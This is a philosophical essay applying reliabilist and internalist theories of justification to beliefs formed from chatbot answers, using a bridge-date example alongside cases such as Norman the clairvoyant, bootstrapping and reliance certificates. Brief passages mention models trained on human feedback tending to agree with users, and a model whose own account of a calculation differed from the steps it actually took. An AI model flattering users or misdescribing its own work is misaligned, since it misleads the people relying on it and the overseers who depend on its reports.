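Bergmann also replies to Huemer's Absurd Speech, in which a person admits that two propositions seem equally worthy of belief but accepts only one. In a 1999 paper, Huemer discussed apparent memories that seem equally strong. He thought a person is justified in believing one that a demon has just created, but not one that preserves a belief she originally formed through wishful thinking. But a person with both memories could make the Absurd Speech about them. Huemer might avoid this problem by giving up his earlier view of memory, but as long as he keeps it, he too allows something other than present appearances to affect whether a belief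 is justified.

Goldman's treatment of two bird-watchers also combines experience with reliability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, an expert and a novice both see a bird land on a branch and correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert presumably matches the features he sees with what he remembers about the species, while the novice guesses out of excitement. Visual experience helps justify the expert's belief because he has a reliable way of using it.

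### Two users and a corrupted model

Suppose Ruth and Nadia install the same chatbot, and neither knows anything about its record. Ruth's questions go to a sound model, but Nadia's go to a copy that an intruder has secretly altered to get nine out of ten bridge dates wrong. Both ask, in the same words, when a particular bridge opened, and both get the same correct answer, 1931. On Goldman's theory, Ruth's belief is justified and Nadia's is not, although nothing in their minds is different.

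This is a small version of the new evil demon problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces it to a 1983 paper by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer and a 1984 paper by Cohen. In Beddor's example, the demon's victim, Renée, seems to pick up her coffee cup when there is no cup, but most people judge that she is as justified as we are in believing what she seems to see.

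Ruth and Nadia's case is less damaging. Even if the two should be treated alike, someone who thinks that users need evidence can say that neither is justified. It would be harder to deny that Nadia was justified if both had spent a month checking the chatbot's dates and the intruder had struck only last night. But then a reliabilist could agree that she was. If she infers from the record that today's answer is probably right, she is using a generally reliable kind of reasoning, even though it led her to a wrong answer this time.

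A reliabilist can say that Nadia, if she has no such record, is blameless but unjustified. She is like a driver whose speedometer has just failed and reads 59 miles per hour while she is doing 61 in a 60 zone. The driver is breaking the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor finds this reply unsatisfying in Renée's case because there seems to be nothing better for Renée to believe. She could hardly be expected to suspend judgement about whether she is holding a cup. The reply is more plausible for Nadia because she could quite easily suspend judgement about a bridge.

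Some other reliabilists judge Renée's perception by how reliable it is in the world of the people assessing her, rather than in her own. We can then call her justified because perception is reliable in our world. This does not help Nadia, who lives in our world, where her chatbot is unreliable.

Another proposal is to measure how well a process works in conditions that allow it to do its job. The developer designed the service to give accurate answers, and the intruder prevented this, so Nadia might be justified after all. But suppose the developer had tried to build an accurate chatbot and failed. Beddor says a device can get its function from its designer's intentions, as a fuel gauge does. If so, users of a chatbot that has never been accurate might be justified because of what its developer hoped to build, and that can't be right.

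Goldman suggests measuring reliability in an environment that nobody has deliberately arranged to fit or conflict with people's beliefs. This would exclude demons, and perhaps intruders. But this standard is hard to apply to chatbots because developers deliberately shape all of them, partly so that people who trust their answers will form true beliefs.

### The clairvoyant and the thermometer

BonJour's example of Norman poses the opposite difficulty. Norman's clairvoyance is reliable, so by Goldman's main clauses he is justified in believing that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that he is not. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so. If he does not, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should regard his belief as a hunch.

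Lehrer's Truetemp is in the same position because a surgeon has secretly implanted in him a very accurate thermometer and a small computer that puts the temperature readings into his thoughts. He later finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, has no idea why, and does not check.

Lyons replies that, to be justified, a belief that does not rest on inference must come from a system that is partly inborn and partly shaped by learning. This excludes Truetemp's device, and Norman's clairvoyance too if it came from a recent accident. Beddor doubts that the origin matters so much. He imagines a clairvoyant species and one member who was born without the power but gained it an hour later through exposure to radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to him just as justified as her relatives'.

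Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have a defeater. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would by now have noticed that his strange hunches kept turning out to be true. Since he has not noticed this, he should conclude that he probably has no such power. Beddor tests this reply on a clairvoyant baby who has not had time to notice whether his hunches come true. When the baby believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen, Beddor is inclined to say that the belief is justified, though others may still feel that something is wrong with it.

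As with the baby, the bridge user's lack of a good record for her source is no sign that the source is poor, since she installed the chatbot only this morning. Unlike Norman and Truetemp, she also knows where the answer came from. So if the chatbot is in fact reliable, a reliabilist can count her belief as justified unless something else she knows about chatbots defeats it.

The case of Norman the clairvoyant gives no reason to prefer phenomenal conservatism to reliabilism, since Huemer treats clairvoyance much as Goldman does. Only someone who thinks Norman's belief would be unjustified even without a defeater has a reason to demand more than either theory does.

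### What reliabilists ask of users and developers

Reliabilists do not require the user to test her chatbot, form an opinion about its accuracy or be able to defend her belief. Goldman rejects a requirement that people have beliefs about how they formed their beliefs, partly because young children and animals would then have no justified beliefs. A nine-year-old who believes a reliable chatbot about the bridge may be as justified as an adult who has read a report on the chatbot's accuracy.

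Her justification depends on things the developer controls and she cannot see. Suppose an overnight update reduces the chatbot's accuracy on bridges from 95 per cent to 40 per cent. If she asks about another bridge the next day, her belief in the answer will not be justified, even though the conversation feels the same. Beliefs she formed before the update remain justified, since on Goldman's theory justification depends on how she formed them. A developer who improves a poor model can also make customers' future beliefs justified without telling them anything.

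For a reliabilist, then, people who follow the default rule will have justified beliefs if they use a good model on subjects it handles well, but not if they use a bad model, however carefully they follow the rule.

This makes reliabilism more useful for assessing a user's belief than for helping her decide what to believe. Goldman notes that we sometimes tell a person who is still undecided that she would be justified in believing something. An engineer who has measured the chatbot's accuracy on little-known bridges could tell the user this, but she cannot draw that conclusion from the measurements herself because she has not seen them. "Believe the chatbot if it is reliable" may be a correct rule, but she needs evidence of reliability before she can tell whether the rule permits her to accept the answer 1931.

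## The demand for evidence that the source is reliable

Anyone who demands evidence that a chatbot is reliable has to say whether people also need such evidence before trusting their eyes, memories and intuitions. Phenomenal conservatives say people do not. Some of their arguments are strong, but those arguments depend on facts about human faculties that may not be true of a chatbot.

### What supports trust in appearances

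BonJour argued in 1985 that anyone who proposes a standard of justification must also argue that beliefs meeting it are likely to be true. He called this argument a metajustification and thought a theory without one was arbitrary. On his view, phenomenal conservatives would have to give a reason to think that what seems true usually is true.

*Phenomenal Conservatism and the Demand for Metajustification* points out that philosophers often leave it unclear whether this reason has to come from the philosopher who defends the principle or from each person who relies on it. BonJour wanted it from both. He asked why an argument that only a philosopher knows should justify anyone else's belief. The bridge user could ask the same about an accuracy report that only her chatbot's developer has read.

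Matthias Steup demands less of the believer. According to Gage (2015), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Subject's Perspective Objection*, Steup thinks a seeming justifies a belief only if the person remembers that her seemings have a good track record. Most adults can meet this condition for their eyesight, but the bridge user cannot meet it for her chatbot because she installed it only this morning.

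Huemer answers BonJour in two ways. He first says that the demand begs the question. Phenomenal conservatives hold that some beliefs are foundational, meaning justified without support from other beliefs. Asking what reasons support a foundational belief assumes that it is not foundational. This is a fair answer to someone who demands reasons from the believer. But a philosopher who says that certain beliefs need no reasons has made a general claim, and we can still ask why we should accept it.

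Huemer does offer some support for the general claim. It seems to him that there is a table in front of him, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that he exists, and all of these are true. When he thinks about such examples, it seems to him that most of what seems true to him is true. This argument uses appearances to show that appearances are reliable. Bergmann considers such circularity harmless when nobody doubts the source, but harmful when the source's reliability is in dispute, as it is between Huemer and BonJour. The argument shows at most that phenomenal conservatism meets its own standard. Reliabilists have a similar problem. William Alston argued that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.

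Huemer also replies that the demand is too strict for ordinary people. Hardly anyone has an argument that sight or memory is reliable, so if people needed one, almost everybody in history would have had almost no justified beliefs. He accepts only the negative condition that a belief is unjustified if the believer thinks, or has grounds to think, that it could be true only by accident.

A regress argument strengthens this answer. Suppose an appearance justifies a person's belief only if she is also justified in thinking that the appearance is relevant to whether the belief is true. That second belief needs support too, and she must be justified in thinking that this support is relevant, and so on. Each belief is more complicated than the one before, and they soon become too complicated for anyone to hold.

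BonJour is not persuaded. He grants that people with nothing else to go on might be blameless for trusting appearances, but says this "does not show that the best we have is good enough". He seems right on this point. Huemer has good grounds for rejecting a demand that nobody could meet, but the fact that we cannot check all our faculties is not evidence that they are accurate.

### Bergmann's dilemma

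Bergmann uses the regress in an argument against internalism in general:

1. Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware, or could become aware, of something that helps to justify it.
2. She must either think of this thing as relevant to the truth or justification of the belief (strong awareness) or merely be aware of it (weak awareness).
3. If internalists require strong awareness, the regress begins and no belief is justified.
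4. If they require only weak awareness, a belief can be justified even though its truth is an accident from the believer's own perspective.
5. Internalists reject reliabilism because it allows such beliefs, as in the case of Norman the clairvoyant. If their own theory allows them too, they lose their main reason for requiring awareness.
6. So nobody should accept internalism.

To show that weak awareness is not enough, Bergmann imagines someone who has the pains of a heart attack but believes she is having one only because she heard a song called "Heart Attack" on the radio. She is aware of her pains, which are good evidence, but from her perspective it is an accident that she is right. He thinks the same could happen when a claim seems true to someone. Because of a severe mental malfunction, she could see no connection between the seeming and the claim, and believe the claim for a silly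 reason.

Gage replies that this person does not base her belief on the seeming, and phenomenal conservatives claim justification only for beliefs based on seemings. Moretti and Piazza make the same point in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Bergmann's Dilemma*. Gage then proposes that a belief is not an accident from someone's perspective if she has a reason for it, bases it on that reason and is not aware of anything that defeats it. BonJour's Norman has no reason for his belief, so it still counts as an accident. Gage adds that internalists have other reasons to hold their view, such as Huemer's self-defeat argument, so they could keep it even without this one.

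These replies rebut Bergmann's example, but they do not explain why basing a belief on a seeming makes its truth less accidental. McAllister argues in *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* that when something seems true to a person, she feels directly aware that her thought matches reality. Someone who feels this way does not regard the truth of her belief as an accident, and because she does not need a second belief about the seeming, no regress begins.

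Critics such as Ali Hasan and Jack Lyons imagine Norman having a vivid seeming that the President is in New York, and they think it does not justify his belief. McAllister suspects that they are imagining an ordinary adult, who would have the kind of defeaters that Huemer also mentions. To lack them, Norman would have to know as little about governments, geography and human abilities as a toddler does. When McAllister pictures Norman this way, he no longer finds the belief accidental.

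His solution works only for people who have the feeling, so it doesn't help a user who reads "1931" and just goes along with it. It may not help even if the date does feel true to her. McAllister thinks ordinary adults know roughly what they can tell about the world, so a seeming that comes from no established ability comes with an undercutting defeater. The bridge user knows that she can't sense when unfamiliar bridges opened.

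### Eyes, clocks and chatbots

Moretti and Piazza also distinguish direct from indirect support for a belief, a distinction that bears on chatbots. A pain in someone's leg directly supports her belief that her leg hurts. It only indirectly supports her belief that the anaesthetic has worn off, because she infers this from the fact that her leg hurts. Moretti and Piazza argue that seemings can support beliefs directly, and that the believer then needs no opinion about whether the seeming is reliable.

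They are stricter about inference. Suppose someone sees white spots on the reddened inside of Andrea's mouth and concludes that Andrea has measles. The spots are a good sign of measles, but if he has no justification for thinking so, he is right only by accident from his own perspective. By this standard, if the bridge user infers the date from the chatbot's reply, she too needs justification for thinking that what the chatbot says is relevant to when the bridge opened. McAllister similarly says that a fingerprint on a murder weapon is evidence against a suspect only for people who know a good deal about how fingerprints work.

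Huemer's replies to BonJour are also much weaker when the source is a chatbot. Asking for reasons for an inferred belief does not beg the question, because nobody claims that the belief is foundational. The demand is not too severe either, since people who failed to meet it would lose only the beliefs they got from chatbots. The regress can also stop, because a user asked for evidence about her chatbot can compare some of the dates it gives with plaques and archives. She has to trust her eyes to read them, but if eyesight needs no prior check, she needs no further evidence.

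Phenomenal conservatives who demand evidence of reliability for chatbots but not for eyesight can argue that visual beliefs rest directly on how things look, while beliefs about the bridge rest on an inference from the chatbot's reply. This is a better reason for the distinction than the claim that people can check chatbots but not eyesight. People can check their eyesight by touching what they see or visiting an optician, though they cannot check all their faculties at once without relying on at least one of them. Being unable to check a source is also no reason to trust it. A castaway with a chatbot on his laptop and no access to records cannot test what it says about bridges, but he has no more reason to believe it than a user at home who could check.

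The demand for evidence is harder to justify when people accept answers out of habit. People who glance at a clock do not usually reason that it shows three, that it is reliable and that it must therefore be three. A practised AI user might likewise come to believe answers as she reads them, without inferring anything. The demand would then lapse for the very users who have stopped thinking about their source. A defender of the demand can reply that such beliefs still depend on the instrument, even if nobody thinks about it. Someone who learns that the clock has stopped still sees its hands at three, but it no longer seems to her to be three o'clock.

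A more serious objection is that a seeming can satisfy the demand. Huemer's theory of inference requires only that the date seem to follow from the reply, and Tucker also denies that a person must be justified in connecting her premises to her conclusion. A phenomenal conservative can side with Moretti and Piazza and require that justification, but by his own principle, a seeming can supply it. If the chatbot seems to the user to be a good source on bridges, and nothing counts against this, she has some justification for thinking that it is, and so meets the demand without checking any of its dates against a record.

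So a phenomenal conservative can consistently require more of a chatbot's user than of someone who trusts her eyes. He can deny that a user is justified in believing a chatbot that seems to her neither reliable nor unreliable. But to insist on a track record, he must either add something to his theory, such as Steup's condition, or argue that people have defeaters for their impressions of how reliable a machine is.

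### Schneider's two tests

Schneider argues in *Chatbot Epistemology* (2025) that ordinary users have neither reliabilist nor internalist justification for believing chatbots. She mainly discusses the models available in August 2024.

Schneider argues that the models are unreliable because they invent answers and nobody can follow how they reach them. She adds that training on human feedback can encourage models to agree with users, and that supplying them with retrieved documents has only partly reduced the inventions. To a reliabilist, it matters how often models invent answers to the kind of question at hand, but Schneider does not say what proportion of their answers are true. The opacity of the models does not matter to a reliabilist. As Schneider herself explains, on this theory someone who sees a coffee cup can be justified in believing it is there without knowing how vision works.

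Schneider also raises what she calls the challenge of diachronic justification. When developers change a model's weights, they change the program, even if they keep its name. She concludes that findings about the old version do not extend to the new one without further study. That may be too strict, since the old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, though weaker.

For internalist justification, Schneider lists four things that a user must be able to tell, or must learn from experts she has reason to trust:

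- how the system generated the answer;
- where the "reasons" behind the answer came from;
- that nobody has tampered with the system;
- how to trace what went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

Ordinary users cannot check whether an AI is reliable. According to Schneider, the citations in a chatbot's reply often have little to do with what it says, and companies tend not to publish how they built and trained their models. Experts outside a company may have no access to a model, while those inside may hesitate to publicise its defects. Even experts with full access understand little of how a model works. The AI company Anthropic traced how its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku did a simple calculation, and found that the steps differed from both those its researchers expected and those the model described. At the time, the researchers needed a few hours to understand the results of such a trace,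 even for a prompt of only tens of words.

Schneider shows convincingly that users cannot meet her four conditions, but internalism does not require them. Nobody can say how a friend's brain produces her reports about closed roads, or trace the fault if she misremembers one, yet a hearer who knows that the friend has always been right has an excellent reason to believe her. BonJour asks for a reason to think that a belief is likely to be true, and a record of past accuracy can be such a reason even if nobody understands the mechanism. If the bridge user had checked her chatbot against fifty plaques, she would have internalist justification for trusting it about similar bridges. She has no such record, so Schneider's verdict about her may still be right, though not because she doesn't know how the model works.

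### Easy knowledge and bootstrapping

If people may trust a source without evidence that it is reliable, they also seem able to get that evidence too easily. Richard Fumerton complained in 1995 that reliabilism would let people use perception to justify their trust in perception, and memory to justify their trust in memory. Jonathan Vogel gave the complaint its best-known form in 2000, with a driver called Roxanne who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. On the first day she sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she believes that the gauge has been right every time and infers that it is reliable.

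This is bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs as evidence that it is reliable. If the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist has to say that Roxanne's belief about the tank is justified each day. She can also see what the gauge reads, and from the reading and her belief about the tank she can infer that the gauge is right. Every step looks acceptable, but she has learned nothing about the gauge, because she has never looked in the tank.

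Stewart Cohen showed that a single step can be enough. Someone sees a table that looks red and believes that it is red. A red table is not a white table under red lights, so she rules out that possibility without checking the lighting. Cohen calls this easy knowledge. The bridge user could likewise accept the chatbot's claim that the bridge opened in 1931 and conclude from it that the chatbot did not make up a false date.

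The problem affects phenomenal conservatives as well as reliabilists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that it arises for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Requiring them to know this first would avoid the problem but bring back the threat of scepticism. McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argues that dogmatists, who hold that experience can justify beliefs immediately, have a solution.

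We can see where the reasoning goes wrong by following a user who does it on a larger scale. She asks her chatbot for the opening dates of 100 bridges and believes every answer. She then marks each one correct, since it matches what she believes, and concludes from a score of 100 out of 100 that the chatbot is reliable. Let h be the hypothesis that it is reliable and e the score. She would have reached the same score with a chatbot that picked years at random, so P(e | h) and P(e) are both 1. By Bayes' theorem,

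P(h | e) = P(h) × 1 / 1 = P(h).

The score leaves the probability that the chatbot is reliable exactly where it was.

Now suppose she compares ten of the dates with the county archive, and all ten match. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right in about 60 per cent of such tests (0.95¹⁰). One that is right 40 per cent of the time would do so about once in 9,500 tests (0.4¹⁰). The result is some evidence that the chatbot is reliable, because a poor one would almost certainly have failed.

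A defender of the default rule can accept all this and say that the user may believe each date without being entitled to believe that all of them are right. If each answer independently has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 100 are correct is about 1 in 38,000. She should expect about ten mistakes, based on the 90 per cent she started with, and her marking does not change that. The defender can therefore keep the default rule and reject bootstrapping, provided he does not use answers accepted under the rule to show that the rule is a good one.

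### Asking again and asking another model

Few people would mark the chatbot's answers in this way, but many ask it, "Are you sure?" A yes is useful only if the chatbot says yes more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Vardi and Sedoc cite research in which models' stated confidence predicted whether their answers were correct, on tasks where researchers could check them. They also cite findings that models are often overconfident, and that the quality of their estimates varies with the model, the task and the way people ask. The user who asked about the bridge does not know how well her chatbot's confidence predicts whether its answers about bridges are correct. To find out, she would need to check some of its dates elsewhere and see whether it had been more confident about the correct ones.

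She could instead ask the chatbot the original question ten times in separate conversations. Suppose it says 1931 four times, 1934 three times and 1928 three times. At most one of these dates is right, so at least six of the ten replies are wrong. If it says 1931 all ten times, the replies are either all right or all wrong. Repetition is a good way to detect dates that the model picks more or less at random, but it can't detect a false date that the model has stored, so consistent replies don't by themselves show that the source is reliable.

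Repeating a question is still better than bootstrapping, because the chatbot can fail the test by giving different answers. Researchers have found that choosing a model's most frequent answer can improve accuracy. A user who knows that this holds for questions like hers can give some weight to ten identical replies. But she is relying on other people having compared repeated answers with the truth.

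Asking a second model comes closer to an independent check. If two models each picked a year at random from 1925 to 1934, they would agree only one time in ten. If both answer 1931, she has some evidence that they are not picking at random. But they may agree because both learned the true date, both learned the same false one, or both chose the most typical year for a bridge of that kind.

How much the second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each errs on 10 per cent of questions, and that when both err, they give the same wrong date. If their errors are independent, both err on 1 per cent of questions (0.1 × 0.1). If six in ten of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, both err on 6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6).

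| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Six in ten errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81 | 86 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98.8% | 93.5% |

The second model exposes nine of the first model's ten mistakes if their errors are independent, but only four if they share errors. With shared errors, the second model's agreement raises the chance that an answer is right only from 90 to 93.5 per cent. The models also disagree less often when they share errors, so a user who judged them by how often they agreed would trust them more in that case, even though their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

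Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text on the web. Schneider adds that chatbots put false information online, which developers may then use to train other chatbots. If a mistake about the bridge's date has spread this way, a third and a fourth model may repeat it. Even a friend who confirms the date may have got it from a chatbot. The archive is a better check because its clerks recorded the date without consulting any of these sources.

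### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc (2026) have turned repeated questioning into a systematic procedure for recommendations that nobody can compare with a known correct answer. They call the result a reliance certificate. A model first chooses between two options, and a program then puts it through four groups of tests:

- **T0** repeats the identical question ten times.
- **T1** asks about the same decision in a different form, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better.
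- **T2** narrows the question. If it was about managers, a narrower version might be about human-resources managers.
- **T3** broadens the question or moves it to a related case, such as all employees.

A model fails a group of tests if it changes its recommendation even once. If the model fails T0 or T1, its recommendation receives "No Warrant". If the model passes those but fails T2, the recommendation receives "Conditional Warrant", because the advice may depend on details that the user left out. If the model fails only T3, the recommendation receives "Basic Warrant", and if it passes everything, the recommendation receives "Strong Warrant".

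Seven models answered 100 questions, such as whether it is safer to travel by motorcycle or by train. The share of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 per cent for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. So even the most consistent model reversed itself on a quarter of the questions when they were reworded or simply repeated. A reversal is not always a fault, since the two options may be about equally good.

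The certificates also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not. Asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100 per cent confidence in their answers and then failed both T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45 per cent confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but it never changed its answer and earned Strong Warrant.

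Vardi and Sedoc compared the certificates with human judgement in two ways. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant (correlations of 0.37 to 0.59). Experts helped to sort another 40 questions into the four categories in advance. Six models' certificates matched the experts' category exactly on 30 to 60 per cent of these questions, compared with an average of 25 per cent for random sorting. Where the experts had identified a better option, every recommendation that earned more than No Warrant agreed with them.

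That last result is the best evidence that stability goes with good advice, at least on questions that experts know the answer to. The agreement among ordinary people is weaker evidence, because people can share mistakes too, or divide over a question that has a clear answer. The participants split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

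Vardi and Sedoc do not claim that the certificate measures truth. They warn that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for every recommendation it makes, because a model with a fixed bias or a false belief may never change its answer. Testing can also miss a version of the question that would have reversed the answer, so limited testing can make a recommendation look better supported than it is.

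The bridge user could use T0 and T1 by repeating and rewording her question. The other two groups are of little use here because the date of a bridge, unlike advice about managers, does not depend on circumstances. If the chatbot keeps saying 1931, she can rule out the possibility that it is picking a new year each time, but it may still be repeating the date of another bridge with the same name.

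The developer can use his 200 bridges with known opening dates to measure how well stability predicts correctness on his own service. Suppose the model gives a stable date for 120 of them and is right about 114 of those, but is right about only 20 of the other 80. A stable answer then has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 67 per cent for answers in general, so he has good reason to hold back the unstable ones. If instead the model is right about 80 of the 120 and 54 of the 80, it gives just as many correct answers overall, but stable answers are about as likely to be correct as unstable ones. He cannot distinguish these cases by questioning the model further, and has to check its answers against the known dates.

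## Which process counts, and how reliable language models are

A developer who checks a chatbot's answers against known facts still has to decide which answers to count together. Suppose he gets these results:

| Answers he counts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Several chatbots, all factual questions | 80% |
| His chatbot, all factual questions | 93% |
| His chatbot, little-known bridges | 67% |
| His chatbot, little-known bridges, web search on | 90% |

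A user asks her chatbot about the bridge with web search off and believes its answer, 1931. She is at once believing a chatbot, believing this particular chatbot, and believing it about a little-known bridge. Suppose a process must be right at least three times in four to justify a belief. On Goldman's theory, her belief is then justified if the process is "believing this chatbot", but not if it is "believing this chatbot about little-known bridges".

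The generality problem is the difficulty of saying which description of a process is the right one for judging its reliability. If a reliabilist chooses a very broad description, such as "believing a chatbot", then everyone who believes a chatbot is equally justified, whether the subject is the capital of France or a footbridge in Wales. If the description is very narrow, such as "believing this chatbot's answer to this question in these words", the process may be either always right or always wrong, because a chatbot that has stored a date may give it every time. Every true answer would then justify belief and no false one would, although it should be possible for a justified belief to be false.

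*Reliabilism Applied*, sotto voce's blog post about using AI to find a bug in a program, asks whether the user is part of the process. The same model gives better help to someone who supplies the error messages than to someone who just types "fix my code". If the user is part of the process, nobody can state the model's reliability without saying who is using it. If she is not, her way of asking is more like an outside condition, such as the light in which someone looks at a mountain goat. The post leaves the question open. It matters less in the bridge example, because people can phrase a request for a date in only a few ways.

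### Two ways to choose a description

One natural solution, counting all the answers that the user would have accepted in the same way, can reward carelessness. Someone who believes every chatbot answer, on any subject, uses a process that is right 93 per cent of the time, so her belief about the bridge counts as justified. A more careful user treats obscure dates separately and accepts the same answer after some thought. Her process is right only 67 per cent of the time, so her belief counts as unjustified.

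Another solution is to keep dividing the questions as long as doing so changes the share of correct answers. Little-known bridges then form their own group, because the chatbot does worse on them, but bridges whose names begin with B probably don't. This treats careless and careful users alike, but it is hard to know where to stop. The division that changes the share most is between bridges whose true date the model has stored and those whose date it hasn't. A reliabilist who divides the questions there is nearly back to counting true answers as justified and false ones as unjustified.

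Neither solution solves the problem, which also affects reliabilist accounts of sight and memory. It is more pressing for chatbots because their accuracy can vary so much between subjects without the user noticing.

### Magnus on truth rates

Magnus doubts that a single truth rate makes sense for chatbots, because their accuracy varies so much between systems, topics, wordings and updates. He says that even apparent improvements are hard to interpret. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly denounced, it may have become more accurate in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

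These are good reasons not to quote one figure for all chatbots, but reliabilists don't need one. Eyesight has no single truth rate either, because its accuracy depends on light and distance, and Goldman concludes that some visual beliefs are better justified than others. Researchers can also measure much of the variation that worries Magnus. For example, AA-Symmetry, a test from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model makes the same decision when testers reorder or reword the options, or negate the question.

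Magnus is more persuasive about users who try to find out which rate applies to them. One common method, which he calls calibration, is to ask a source about things one already knows and, if it does well, to trust it about the rest. He tried this with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, using a claim in the philosophy of science called the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, its answer could be quite good, but when he then asked how the thesis was connected with that argument, it produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong.

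Magnus says it would be a coincidence if an ordinary expert became unreliable just where the reader's own knowledge ends, but with a chatbot it may not be, because the chatbot and the reader both tend to know about famous things. The bridge user who tests her chatbot on the Golden Gate Bridge and Tower Bridge is therefore measuring the wrong process, since she needs to know how reliable it is about bridges she doesn't know. The example also shows that earlier questions in a conversation can change how reliable the next answer is, so a description of the process may have to include them.

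### Computational reliabilism

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) adapts Goldman's theory to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs *would* be true most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. Reliability is therefore a propensity, which can differ from the algorithm's record so far. A chatbot that has correctly answered the only question it was asked about bridges might still get most other questions about them wrong.

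To credit an algorithm with reliability, Durán looks at three types of "reliability indicator":

- **Technical performance** includes low error rates, well-kept data and tests against independent evidence. It also includes learning from past failures, such as the software of the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing.
- **Scientific practice** concerns how well the developers and the experts they consult have built the concepts and theories of the field into the algorithm.
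- **The social construction of reliability** covers debate, replication and further testing by the people who have to decide whether to accept the outputs.

The developer of the bridge service could look for all of these. He could measure the model's accuracy on his 200 bridges, ask a historian whether "opened" in his data means the ceremony or the first traffic, and publish the results so that local historians can dispute them.

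Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals by their facial features. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Durán argues that this score would not justify believing that a given person is a criminal, because the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime.

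His verdict seems right, but a reliabilist can reach much of it by considering the range of cases in which the network is used. Roughly 40 per cent of the photos showed people whom courts had convicted or police were looking for. Suppose the network sorts 95 per cent of each group correctly. In that collection, about 93 per cent of the people it labels criminal belong to the criminal group. In a town where one person in a hundred belongs to that group, the figure falls to about 16 per cent. Believing the same network when it labels someone criminal is therefore a reliable process in the collection but not in the town.

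Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. He gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He says it succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgement.

He does not explain how the indicators confer reliability, which matters for the bridge user. If good testing and expert advice help make the chatbot reliable, her belief can be justified though she has never heard of them. If they are evidence of its reliability, they can also satisfy someone who demands such evidence, but only when the user knows about them.

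### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in 2020 that the kind of mistakes an algorithm makes matters as well as the number. He argued that a single egregious error can undermine the belief that a source knows what it is talking about, even if it barely changes the error rate. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software included modules that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software to store, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. A chatbot that dated a steel suspension bridge to 1631 would raise a similar worry about its other dates.

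*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives different replies for different causes of error. If an error is a random accident, Durán says, the people relying on the algorithm have had bad luck and may still regard it as reliable. To find out whether an error is random, they can run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If it makes the same serious error again, the fault is probably systematic.

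This test works poorly for language models. A model that lacks information about when a bridge opened may answer 1928, then 1934, then 1941. It never repeats an error, but the errors are not bad luck, because the model is unreliable about that bridge. Durán can answer that he means the test only for algorithms that are otherwise reliable, but then someone must already have counted their errors to establish that they are.

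Other errors occur because conditions have changed. A program that recognises uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Durán would suspend the judgement that it is reliable until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program. People similarly distrust their view of a barn in fog and trust it again when the fog clears. Durán also requires anyone who has used a poor indicator, such as facial features as a sign of criminality, to give it up once a better one is available.

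Sometimes nobody has thought of the indicator that would have caught the error. NarxCare, a program used to help assess patients for drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and the wider community to examine the case, and allows their judgement to override other indicators.

These replies show that one terrible mistake need not discredit an algorithm everywhere. But several of them defend its reliability by describing the process more narrowly, for instance by limiting it to unmasked faces or to patients without medicated pets. If developers may exclude each kind of failure after it happens, almost any algorithm will be reliable on the remaining cases. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a way to determine the range over which they measure reliability. Without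 one, the exclusions help a user only if she can tell in advance that they don't apply to her. The bridge user can't tell whether the chatbot confuses her bridge with another.

### Transmission without reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably pass on information for which they have no reflective justification. Someone who understands a proof of Pythagoras' theorem can access and evaluate the reasons for believing it. According to Hila, a model cannot, but it can still pass on the theorem because people have already established it. People also depend on reasons they have never examined. For example, commuters crossing a bridge rely on structural engineers' standards without knowing the equations behind them.

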